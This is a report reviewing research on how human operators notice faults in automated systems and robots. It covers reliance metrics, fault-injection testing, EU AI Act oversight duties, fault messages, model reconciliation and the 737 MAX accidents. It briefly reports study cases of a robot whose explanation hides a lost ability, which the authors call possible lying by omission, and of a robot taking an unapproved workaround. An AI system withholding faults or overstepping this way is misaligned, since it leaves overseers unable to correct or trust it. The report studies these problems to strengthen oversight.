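The table shows two hypothetical operators who each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Each would be right 70 times without the system, and the system is right 80 times.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Finally correct: cautious operator | Finally correct: deferential operator |
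|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Correct | 22 | 11 | 20 |
| Correct | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 78 |

Both operators give 78 correct answers, but the cautious one has a RAIR of 50 per cent (11 of 22) and an RSR of 75 per cent (9 of 12), while the deferential one has a RAIR of 91 per cent and an RSR of zero. If a fault cut the system's reliability to 50 per cent and neither operator changed their habits, the cautious one would get about 69 cases right and the deferential one about 49.

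Cruder measures are common, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. The cautious operator agrees with the system in 80 per cent of cases and the deferential one in 98 per cent, but these figures don't measure how much of the agreement was justified.

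Low scores can also have different causes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. If the cases in the table contained enough information for perfect judgement, the best possible score would be 92, so the cautious operator loses 14 points. If the advice had been right in all 14 of the 34 disagreements where this operator accepted it, the score would have been 84. Eight of the lost points therefore come from accepting too rarely and six from accepting in the wrong cases. An accurate statement of the system's overall reliability might recover some of the eight, but recovering the six would require information about individual cases.

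In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and half also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised RAIR from 30 to 39 per cent, a borderline result, while RSR did not change significantly. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. But both ratios need many cases. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them by design. Since people were right only slightly more than half the time on their own, each person's RSR probably depended on about four reviews.

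Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because these cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice. This can exclude important cases after a fault, when wrong advice may confirm an operator's own mistake. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe another scheme, which they call the dominance view, that counts such cases as detrimental.

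Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the reliance that researchers are trying to measure. The method also doesn't suit operators who monitor an autopilot, because they give no answer before the system acts. Researchers can instead count how many of the system's wrong actions these operators stop and how many of its right ones they interrupt.

### Injecting a fault

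None of these measures directly shows whether an explanation helps people notice a change. To test that, researchers have to introduce a change and see what operators do, as Schlicker and colleagues did with their heart-sound classifier. A complete test would go roughly as follows.

1. Operators work with a system that performs as advertised for long enough to form stable expectations. Their instructions tell them to report anything that could affect safe operation, without mentioning faults.
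2. Chance decides who gets the explanation under test and, separately, whose session will contain a change. The rest are control sessions, which run to the end unchanged.
3. At an unpredictable moment, the researchers disable a function or make it less reliable, without announcing it. Any message that the real system would display still appears.
4. The researchers log every unprompted report, with its time and content, and every takeover or extra check.
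5. The session continues for a fixed period, whether or not the operator has noticed anything.
6. Questions follow, from open to specific: did anything unusual happen, did the system change, when, and which tasks can it still do?

The test must continue long enough after the change for an operator to be able to detect it. Even an ideal observer needs about 21 checked outputs to detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, so failure to detect it after ten would mostly reflect a lack of evidence rather than the operator's ability.

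The order of the questions matters because asking about a change hints that one occurred. In the heart-sound experiment, many more people mentioned a change once the researchers had asked. Unprompted reports are closer to real supervision, where nobody asks at the right moment. Prompted reports can include vague suspicions that people didn't think worth mentioning, but they need control sessions even more. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) compared ratings of perceived change among people whose system had improved, stayed the same or deteriorated. The constant group made it possible to measure the effects of improvement and deterioration separately. People with a deteriorating system gave lower ratings than people with a constant one, but this difference was much smaller than the one between an improving system and a constant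 one.

Controls also protect against an explanation that merely makes people jumpy. Suppose 30 per cent of operators without an explanation report a fault when there is one, and 5 per cent do so when there is none. With the explanation, the figures are 60 and 25 per cent. Detection has doubled, but so has the readiness to cry wolf, and more than doubled. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′, where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

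d′ = z(share reporting a fault when there is one) − z(share reporting a fault when there is none)

d′ is about 1.12 without the explanation and about 0.93 with it. The explanation has made operators more willing to report a fault but no better at telling whether there is one. It may still be worthwhile if a missed fault is catastrophic and a false alarm leads only to a phone call. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes signal-detection tests for people who check automated work, partly because the same tests can reveal automation bias.

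A second kind of control, used in software testing, is a harmless change. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes tests of programs written by AI agents, where the controls include runs with no change and runs with a change that leaves the program working. An operator test could likewise include a harmless change, such as a new message layout, to show whether people respond to lost capability or to anything unfamiliar.

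An analysis of detection times needs to include operators who never notice the fault. For example, two groups of ten might each be observed for 60 outputs after a change. In the first, four people notice, after 10, 14, 18 and 22 outputs. In the second, eight people notice, after 10, 14, 18, 22, 30, 38, 46 and 54. Averaging only those who noticed gives 16 outputs for the first group and 29 for the second, so the second group looks slower even though twice as many of its members noticed the fault. Statisticians call the missing times censored because they know only that those times are longer than 60 outputs. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles this by tracking the share of people who have not yet detected the fault. In this example, half of the second group had noticed by output 30, while only four of the ten people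 in the first group had noticed by output 60.

Finally, detecting a problem is useful only if operators then respond appropriately. They may instead stop using functions that still work, or fail to regain control. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) tested only recovery. Researchers gave a robot a position error of about four centimetres and assumed that the operator would miss it at the first check, then notice it on camera once the robot was moving. The operator stopped the robot and finished the job by hand. The paper concludes that the system gives operators the tools they need to detect and manage faults. The trial supports the claim about managing faults, but it did not test detection because the procedure assumed that the operator would notice the error.

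### One surprise per person

After the first failure, participants know that the system can fail and that the experiment may be about failure, so they check more, or at least differently. A second fault in the same session therefore tests how well forewarned people find faults, and a study of how people respond to unexpected faults can get only one observation from each participant.

Repeated faults are still useful for other purposes, such as measuring how large a loss of reliability must be before people report it. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with 60 participants in which an aid started out 75 or 90 per cent reliable and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without notice. They calculated how large the loss had to be for half the reports to have come in after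 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. The required loss shrank with longer monitoring, but from the middle of the session it was larger for the aid that had started at 90 per cent. The evidence alone would suggest the opposite, because a five-point drop from 90 per cent provides about twice as much evidence per output as one from 75. One possible reason is that people who see an error in every fourth output tend to report a failure whether or not anything has changed. Each participant went through several conditions, so the thresholds probably apply to people who are already watching for failures.

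With one observation per person, tests of surprise need many people. Suppose researchers expect 30 per cent of operators to detect a fault without an explanation and 60 per cent with one. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference (the test's power) and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and the number needed in each group is approximately:

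n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 39.2

Detecting a 30-point difference requires about 40 people per group, all of whom experience the fault. Stricter formulas give between 42 and 49. An explanation that raised detection only from 30 to 45 per cent would require about 160 per group. The control sessions need about another 47 per group to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent from one of 25 per cent, so a full test of one explanation would involve about 174 people. With 24 in each group, as Schlicker and colleagues had, the chance of finding even the 30-point difference is only slightly above 50 per cent.

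### Whom to test, on what, and for how long

Researchers often test explanations on students and online volunteers because the studies need many participants. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the studies averaged about 309 participants. Few employers could spare even half that many licensed pilots or control-room operators. If operators work in crews, each crew detects or misses a change or error as a group, so forty observations require forty crews.

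Novices are suitable for testing basic perception or memory, such as whether people see a message at all. They are less suitable when detection depends on knowing what the correct output would have been. Professionals have more knowledge to check the output against, but they also bring habits and expectations, and many expect a failure when they are in a simulator. Expertise also doesn't guarantee accurate self-report. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), experienced participants used a system whose accuracy changed partway through. Five said their trust had fallen over time, although their system had become more accurate.

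Researchers often test explanations with a proxy task, such as predicting an AI's output, because it takes few resources and is easy to score. The mismatches that Hoffman and colleagues cite suggest that an explanation may make people better at predicting without making them better at supervising. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, which lets researchers decide exactly when it goes wrong. But scripted errors may be scattered at random, unlike the errors that many real faults cause. The most informative test of an explanation meant for control rooms would use the real displays and a fault copied from an incident report.

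Long exposure to a system is harder to reproduce in a test. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. An operator in service may have seen thousands of good outputs before the first bad one. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that ratings of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then stayed about level. If familiarity raises expectations of a particular system in the same way, a one-hour test will overstate how readily people notice its failure. It may also overstate the explanation's benefit, because people may lose interest in reading explanations after months of use.

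### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limits and monitor their operation, including by detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The high-risk category includes many uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

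These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 prescribes no fault-injection test, detection rate or time limit. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics fixed in advance, but does not require them to measure whether overseers notice a fault. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer one way to make the oversight requirement more concrete by distinguishing three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting inadequate behaviour, and relying on the system so well that the person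 and the AI together outperform either alone. Takeover exercises would test the first and fault injection the second. The two reliance ratios, together with overall performance, would test the third.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from the people who watch aggregate results over days or weeks. A provider would have to decide which of them to test. When a fall in reliability is too small for a lone operator to detect, testing the people who see the aggregate results would make more sense.

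## What should a system say when a fault has changed what it can do?

Fault injection can show whether a message about a fault helps operators, but designers first have to decide what the message should include. They can make that decision only for faults the system detects.

### The contents of a fault message

Suppose a wheeled rover is inspecting steel drums in a nuclear waste store when its gripper stops closing. A message to its operator could contain up to six kinds of information.

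| Content | Example | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The gripper does not close | Recognising that a part has failed, not just one attempt |
| Cause | Probably a broken motor cable | Choosing a repair |
| Tasks lost or less reliable | Lifting objects, taking swabs | Not assigning these tasks |
| Tasks that remain | Driving, filming, measuring radiation | Continuing to use these functions |
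| Certainty | Three attempts to close it failed; nobody has inspected the cable | Deciding whether to check first |
| Recommended action | Give the swabs to another rover | Responding quickly |

The "PROT LOST" message on flight 447 was a vague version of the third row. Designers can easily forget to mention the remaining tasks because nothing is wrong with them. But an operator who reads only about losses may stop using the rover altogether, which is under-reliance.

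The system should also tell operators how long the change will last. On flight 447, alternate law remained in effect after the false speed readings ended. Operators can easily assume that a change is over once its symptom disappears.

An operator with seconds to act can't read all this. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest giving less detail in an emergency, so that the explanation doesn't take up time the operator could use to avert the danger. Whether a short message should include the cause depends on whether the operators' procedures start from causes or from symptoms. An operator can avoid using a broken gripper without knowing why it broke, but on flight 447, naming the cause could have pointed the pilots to the right procedure.

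The evidence for the failure may also be much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The rover's sensors register directly that the gripper has not closed, but the broken cable is only a guess based on the missing motor current. If the message presents both as equally certain, a technician may replace a good cable.

### Model reconciliation

How much of this information an operator needs depends on what they already believe. Model reconciliation, a method from automated planning (the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions), offers a precise way to choose what to tell them. Chakraborti and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe it in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*.

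The method compares two models of the robot. One is the model that the robot's planning software uses, which lists the current facts, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of every action. The other is an estimate of what the operator believes about these things. A plan makes sense to the operator if it is the lowest-cost way to reach the goal according to the operator's model. If it isn't, the software looks for corrections to the operator's model that would make it the lowest-cost plan. Every correction must be true according to the software's model.

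Write M for the operator's presumed model, E for a set of corrections, C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The corrections explain the plan if:

C(π, M + E) = C*(M + E)

In the waste store, the rover has to measure the radiation at a drum at the far end. A fallen pipe blocks the direct aisle. With a working gripper, the rover would lift the pipe aside and drive through, which would take five minutes. Because the gripper no longer works, the rover drives round by the outer wall, which takes eight. An operator who has not heard about the gripper sees it take the slower route for no apparent reason.

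The software can record the lost ability in the model by deleting the action "lift pipe", or by keeping the action and adding a requirement, "gripper works", which is currently false. Either change rules out the aisle. Adding a requirement is usually better for a fault, because every other action that uses the gripper can share it. Changing whether "gripper works" is true then updates all of those actions at once, both after the fault and after a repair. A requirement can also express a partial loss, such as "object weighs less than 2 kilograms" if the gripper still closes weakly. A drop in reliability is harder to express, because the basic models cannot represent an action that works seven times in ten, although researchers have extended the method to models with probabilities.

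Suppose the operator is also wrong about a service corridor. The corridor route would take only six minutes, but the operator thinks its door is shut. The door is open, but the operator doesn't know about a step behind it that the rover can't climb. The table shows which route looks best to the operator after different corrections.

| Corrections the operator has received | Best route in the operator's model | Does the rover's route make sense? |
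|---|---|---|
| None | Aisle, 5 minutes | No |
| Gripper has failed | Outer wall, 8 minutes | Yes |
| Gripper has failed, corridor door is open | Corridor, 6 minutes | No |
| Gripper has failed, corridor has a step | Outer wall, 8 minutes | Yes |
| All three | Outer wall, 8 minutes | Yes |

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections after which the plan looks best to the operator. Here the only correction needed is that the gripper has failed. But if a colleague then mentions that the corridor door is open, the operator will again wonder why the rover is going the long way round, even though both facts are true.

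A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that no later true correction can overturn. For the rover, it consists of the failed gripper and the step. It can omit the open door, because an operator who knows about the step will not expect the rover to use the corridor.

The shorter explanation isn't always part of the longer one. Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. For an operator who knows none of this, "driving requires a tucked arm" explains why the robot tucks its arm first. But if the operator later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan seems to be missing a step. The explanation that still holds after the operator learns this uses two other facts, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the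 arm lowers it.

After a fault, operators keep learning facts from other messages and from colleagues, so the longer explanation is probably worth an extra line. Finding either kind of explanation can be slow because, in the worst case, the software has to solve a planning problem for every combination of differences between the two models. Twenty differences give more than a million combinations. Sreedharan and colleagues describe faster approximations, but these don't guarantee that the plan will look best.

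In one user study, people judged the plans of a simulated robot moving around a building and could ask for explanations, which revealed details missing from their own map. Most participants correctly identified which plans were valid and optimal. In another study, participants wrote the explanations themselves, and when the researchers asked them to be brief, most of their explanations were minimally complete. These results suggest that the method matches how people explain a plan. But the researchers had told participants to evaluate the plans, so the studies did not test whether explanations help people notice a fault.

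The method also falls short for lasting faults because it explains only the current plan, which the lost ability may not affect. If no pipe had fallen, the rover would drive down the aisle with or without a gripper, so the method would give no explanation involving the gripper. The operator might learn of the failure only after asking for a swab. A message about a capability change has to cover the tasks that the operator might assign next. Designers could apply the same test to a list of likely tasks and look for the smallest set of corrections that makes the rover's plan for each task look best.

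An operator with a correct model can still draw the wrong conclusions from it. The method assumes the operator will work out unaided that a failed gripper rules out the aisle. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfect reasoners, so under time pressure it is safer for the system to state the consequence as well as the fault.

### When the estimate of the operator is wrong

Suppose the operator thinks the rover pushes pipes aside with its bumper. The message "gripper has failed" is true, but the aisle still looks usable to the operator, so the detour looks like a mistake. The operator may send the rover back into the aisle, where it will stop at the pipe. The software's estimate of what the operator believes was wrong, so it has already marked the plan as explained and sends nothing more.

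The opposite mistake, failing to report a fault the operator doesn't know about, can be worse. The rover may have reported the broken gripper to an operator on the previous shift. If the software then treats the failure as known, the new operator gets no message, sees an unexplained detour and may suspect the navigation system, which is working.

One solution is to allow for several possible models of what the operator knows. Suppose the software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the operator knows that moving the pipe requires the gripper. The message "gripper has failed" then has a 0.7 probability of explaining the detour. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the explanation's robustness. Adding "moving the pipe requires the gripper" to the message raises the robustness to 1. They call such an explanation *conformant*, because it works for every model that the software treats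 as possible.

The paper's example is a rescue robot that cannot use its hands. The human commander may or may not hold each of four beliefs, so the software has 2⁴ = 16 possible models of what she believes. A set of three corrections works for all 16, but one of them is something the commander already knows.

Telling people what they already know can annoy them and may reduce their trust, so Sreedharan and colleagues also describe *conditional* explanations, in which the robot first asks what the person knows. The rover's operator might see "Do you know that moving the pipe requires the gripper?" and get the second correction only after answering no. Most operators would avoid reading an unnecessary line, but they would all have to answer a question, which makes this a poor choice in an emergency.

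Asking questions can also leave the operator ignorant of the fault. In the rescue example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. She does, and that is enough to make the robot's plan look best to her, so the robot explains nothing more and she never learns that it can't use its hands. Sreedharan and colleagues note that this could count as lying by omission. After a fault, a better default is probably to report the lost ability to whoever is on duty, even if the software estimates that they already know.

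### Naming the failed action or the reason

Several experiments have compared messages about robot failures, but participants could see the failures happen. In *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) showed 45 online volunteers twelve videos of a simulated Fetch robot failing to pick up and deliver household objects. One group got no explanation. Another was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not move its arm to the object. A third was also told the context, such as that the object was too far away. After each video, participants identified the failed action and chose a solution.

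Both kinds of message helped people identify the failed action. People who were also told the context were significantly better at choosing a solution than people told only which action had failed. Compared with people who received no message, those told only the action were more confident that they knew what had failed, but they didn't find it significantly easier to decide what to do.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) had five groups diagnose a robot's failures. Each person diagnosed six failures unaided and then twelve more with their group's message, if any, and the researchers measured the improvement. Some messages included the last action the robot had completed, which the researchers call history. They excluded ten people who had diagnosed everything correctly without help, which left 70 in the analysis, with 13 to 15 in each group.

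People whose messages included the context improved more at identifying the cause than people who were told only which action failed (p = 0.014) or given no explanation (p = 0.0012). At choosing a solution, they had a significant advantage only over people given no explanation, so the earlier finding about solutions received weaker support. Messages that included history also did better than no message, but this does not show that the history itself helped.

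The 2021 study also separated failures that people could see, such as an object hidden behind another, from internal ones, such as a fault in the system that controls the robot's motors. For internal failures, participants diagnosed the problem better with the message that gave both context and history than with no message (p = 0.0018). These failures resemble the faults that change a system's capabilities, but in both studies the robot had visibly stopped and participants answered a questionnaire about why. They did not have to notice the problem unprompted or work out which other tasks the robot could still do.

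The experimenters wrote most of these messages by hand. Das and colleagues also trained neural networks to write them from the robot's data. In 2020, the network chose the right wording 89.7 per cent of the time, but it described 19.6 per cent of the motor-control failures as normal navigation. An operator who read that description would be no better off than if the robot had reported nothing.

The 2021 networks averaged 81.8 per cent in an office they had not seen in training. A second experiment, with 41 people, found no significant difference between generated and handwritten messages, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, it could have missed a real one. The researchers had also chosen the best of ten networks by its results on simulated failures in the same office, so its messages were probably better than those an operator would get in a new setting.

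### Warning before a failure or explaining it afterwards

If a system can predict that it will fail at a task, it can warn the operator before trying. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested such warnings with videos of a robot that was supposed to pick up a screw and put it in a parts tray. An experimenter caused one of three problems: the screw bin was empty, the bin moved while the robot was looking for screws, or the tray was out of reach. Each of 186 online participants saw all three problems, each with a different kind of message. The baseline message was "I could not complete my task." The late message named the failed action, and the early message named the cause and the step the robot would be unable to complete.

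| Cause of the failure | Chose the right cause: baseline message | Late message | Early message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Parts tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The early message did best in every case. People also trusted the robot most with it (4.47 on a seven-point scale, against 4.08 with the late message and 3.66 with the baseline), and 127 of the 186 preferred it. But the early and late messages differed in content as well as timing, so people may have chosen the right cause more often because the early message stated the cause, not because it came sooner.

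The timing ratings suggest that content had at least some influence. The baseline and late messages appeared at the same point, after the robot had failed, but people agreed more strongly that the late message came at an appropriate time (4.35 versus 3.76). Sending the same message at two different times would separate the effects of content and timing.

The late message could also mislead people. When the bin was empty, a typical late message was that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. Just over half of the people who received the late message concluded that the bin contained screws that the robot had failed to detect. A worker who believed this would check the camera instead of refilling the bin. People often did not realize that they had misunderstood. With the baseline message, their average confidence in their diagnosis was 5.21 out of 7, although for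 two of the three problems only a quarter to a third of them were right.

The main argument for an early warning is that someone can act on it, for example by refilling the bin before the robot reaches for a screw. LeMasurier and colleagues could not test that benefit because their participants only watched videos. A drawback of early warnings is that some predicted failures will not happen. A few participants also thought it reasonable for a robot to try to solve the problem itself before reporting it.

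A system can report a broken part immediately or wait until a task needs it. If the rover reports its broken gripper at once, the operator may have no use for the information yet and may forget it. If it waits until someone requests a swab, the operator may already have planned the day around one. A sensible compromise would be to report the fault at once and remind the operator when they assign an affected task. None of these experiments tested that combination.

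### When the robot works around the problem

Some robots can find another way to do a task without asking anyone. This can hide a lost ability, because the task still gets done. An explanation may then be the operator's only sign that anything has changed.

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) call such workarounds repairs in *REX*. In their online study, 162 people each read one of six stories about a household robot that could not do what someone had asked. In one story, the user wanted the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household had told the robot not to use the counter, so it put them on the table. Each person saw four versions of their story in random order.

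| Version | Considered the robot's action appropriate | Considered the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No repair, no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, with the type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Repair, with the reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, with reasons for the problem and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The robot did the same thing in the last three versions, but approval of its action rose from 48 to 77 per cent as the explanation became fuller. Trust and satisfaction were also higher with the two fuller explanations than with the briefest one. No version had a repair without an explanation, so the difference between the first two rows could come from either the repair or the explanation.

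These are measures of how much people liked the robot's behaviour. An explanation that makes people approve more of the same action might also make them accept a bad workaround. In one story, however, the robot was physically unable to walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65 per cent of responses across the versions with a repair considered this inappropriate.

Lee and colleagues also report that about a quarter of the responses to the fuller explanations mentioned learning what the robot could and could not do. This is an encouraging sign that such explanations might help people understand capability changes, but the researchers did not check whether those people could predict what the robot would be able to do next.

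In a follow-up study, 24 people talked to a physical robot about workarounds that could compromise safety or privacy, or create extra work. Of the eight who discussed safety, seven called the risks severe and five thought the robot should not carry out such workarounds automatically. A robot in a waste store should probably also get approval before a risky workaround, although the study's participants were volunteers thinking about their homes, not trained operators.

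### How a system can track its own assumptions

To send any of these messages, the system must detect that something it depends on is no longer true. LeMasurier and colleagues did this with assumption checkers, small programs that continually test a condition the robot's task depends on, such as whether it has a current camera image. Ordinary failure detection reports that an action has failed, while a checker can report which condition is no longer met, often before the robot attempts the action. In their system, programmers chose the conditions and inserted the checkers by hand.

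In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich also estimate how broken assumptions affect the task. Their simulated robot arranged nine coloured blocks on a table. Software learned from 47 earlier trials how the results of the checks related to success or failure. During a new trial, it could report which assumptions were false, how likely the robot was to succeed, and how that chance would change if a particular assumption had a different status.

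In one example, the estimated chance of success fell to about 5 per cent. According to the message, it would have been 75 per cent if the robot had been able to grip the blocks for the final set-up. The estimate soon rose to 75 per cent, and according to a second message, it would have been 90 per cent if blocks had not been out of reach. These comparisons could help an operator rank the problems, since the first lowered the estimate by 70 percentage points and the second by only 15.

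On the 19 trials that Cao and colleagues kept for testing, the estimated chances of success were off by about 9 percentage points on average, though so few trials give only a rough measure of accuracy. The researchers judged the messages themselves and did not test them with operators, who might have struggled with variable names such as "flip_hay". In the printed example, the second message still lists the gripping assumption as false, although the accompanying text says it had become true. This may be a mistake, but an operator in a real task would have to decide which to believe.

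Cao and colleagues looked for explanations at points where the estimated chance of success changed sharply. The same changes could trigger messages during operation. But this trigger, like an explanation of the current plan, can miss faults that don't affect the current task. For example, a rover that only has to measure radiation can lose its gripper without any change in its chance of success. To catch lasting changes, the system should also send a message when an important assumption stays false, even if the current task doesn't depend on it.

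A system should wait until an assumption has stayed false for several checks before it alerts the operator, because checkers make mistakes. Suppose a checker runs once a second and wrongly reports a problem in 5 per cent of checks. If every report triggered a message, the operator would get about 180 false alarms an hour. If the system waited for three such reports in a row and the mistakes were independent, there would be about one false alarm every two hours, but real warnings would arrive two seconds later. Real mistakes tend to cluster, for instance when dust covers a camera, so three reports might not be enough.

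Once a check has found a lasting fault, the system still has to work out which tasks the fault affects. Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that could help. An operator could ask why a robot can't do something, and the software would answer by running its decision process for that task without moving the robot. In their example, a rover in a nuclear waste store does not approach a waypoint because the waypoint is too close to a drum. After a fault, the software could do the same dry run for every task on the operator's list to find which ones the robot can still do. They had not yet built the system when they described it, and its answers would depend on an up-to-date model of the rover. If the gripper has failed but the model still lists it as working, the dry run will wrongly show that the rover can take swabs.

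## How can an operator see a fault that the system has not detected?

A rover can report a broken gripper only if its sensors detect the fault. An undetected fault produces no message, so the operator has to find it some other way. Two Boeing 737 MAX crews faced this problem within minutes of take-off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were less than four months old (Daniels, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*, 2020).

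In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. Its purpose was to push the nose down when the aircraft was in or close to a stall. It did so by adjusting the trim, the setting of the horizontal tail surface that holds the nose up or down without constant force from the pilot. According to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, the original version needed only three conditions to activate:

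1. The measured angle of attack was above a threshold.
2. The autopilot was off.
3. The wing flaps were fully retracted.

MCAS then trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds and repeated this for as long as the conditions remained true. This logic did not check whether the measured angle of attack was plausible.

According to van Paassen and colleagues, the angle-of-attack reading was high from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. A stalled aircraft doesn't do that, so they argue that anyone who saw both the reading and the normal climb would have suspected the sensor. But the pilots' instruments did not show the angle of attack.

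The pilots saw the consequences of the false reading instead. The captain's display used the same sensor to correct its air-pressure measurements, so it showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. The sensor also set off a low-airspeed warning and the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The difference in speed between the two sides also triggered a warning about the system that adjusts how heavy the controls feel. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to treat an MCAS failure as runaway trim, a known emergency with its own checklist. But by the time the flaps were up and MCAS activated, the crews were already trying to diagnose several other problems.

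The movement of the trim wheels was also a poor clue to a fault, because the autopilot and another automatic function turn them in ordinary flight on every 737. Crews who knew little or nothing about MCAS had no reason to expect a third cause.

Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS can activate only if the two angle-of-attack sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees and it has not already activated during the same episode of high readings. Comparing the sensors lets the system detect a fault it would otherwise miss, although a disagreement does not show which sensor is wrong. Agreement does not prove that both are right either, because one cause can disable several sensors at once, as ice did on Air France flight 447.

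### Hidden by design

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the MAX accidents to distinguish two opposite meanings of "transparency". In human-factors research, it means that operators can see into the automation. In fields such as computer networking, it means that users see through the technology as if it weren't there. MCAS was transparent in the second sense, and the paper cites emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that this was intentional. A later journal article from the same institutions, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, calls the case a catastrophic failure of automation transparency.

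Hiding automation is sometimes justified. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of digital engine control, which keeps an aircraft engine within safe limits so reliably that giving pilots direct control would not improve safety. Having fewer things to watch also leaves an operator more attention for other tasks. But this argument holds only if the automation is very reliable or its failures are harmless. MCAS met neither condition, because it could push the nose down repeatedly based on data from a single sensor.

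The accidents also raise the question of what counts as an automation failure. MCAS ran as programmed, so a narrow definition would put the failure in the sensor. Researchers disagreed on the same question about the nuclear simulator study, in which a valve failed but the computerised procedures kept working. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a broader classification in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). The right-hand column below applies it to the 737 MAX.

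| Category | Typical problem | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Part of the automation breaks or has a programming error | None, since MCAS ran as programmed |
| Systemic automation failure | Parts interact badly, or working automation receives bad data | One false reading activated MCAS and several alarms |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design prevents people from following or controlling the automation | Pilots could not see the reading that MCAS used |
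| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People lack training or hold mistaken beliefs | Crews knew too little about MCAS to recognise it |

The main objection in the published commentaries is to how the taxonomy attributes problems to causes. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points out that one problem can belong in several categories. The taxonomy lists poor training as a human or organisational problem, but operators may need so much training only because the interface is hard to learn from. The labels may also affect who is blamed. After an accident, "automation failure" draws attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, and neither leads investigators to the company or the regulator. The last row of the table supports her point, because the pilots did not know about MCAS as a result of decisions about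 its design and their training. Chiou would allow several labels for each case, and she thinks even an imperfect list could help people who test systems.

An operator sees symptoms, and a bad sensor and a programming error can produce the same unwanted dive. The fault categories seem most useful to someone planning a fault-injection test, as a reminder to include automation that keeps running on bad data as well as automation that suddenly stops.

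### Putting the mismatch on display

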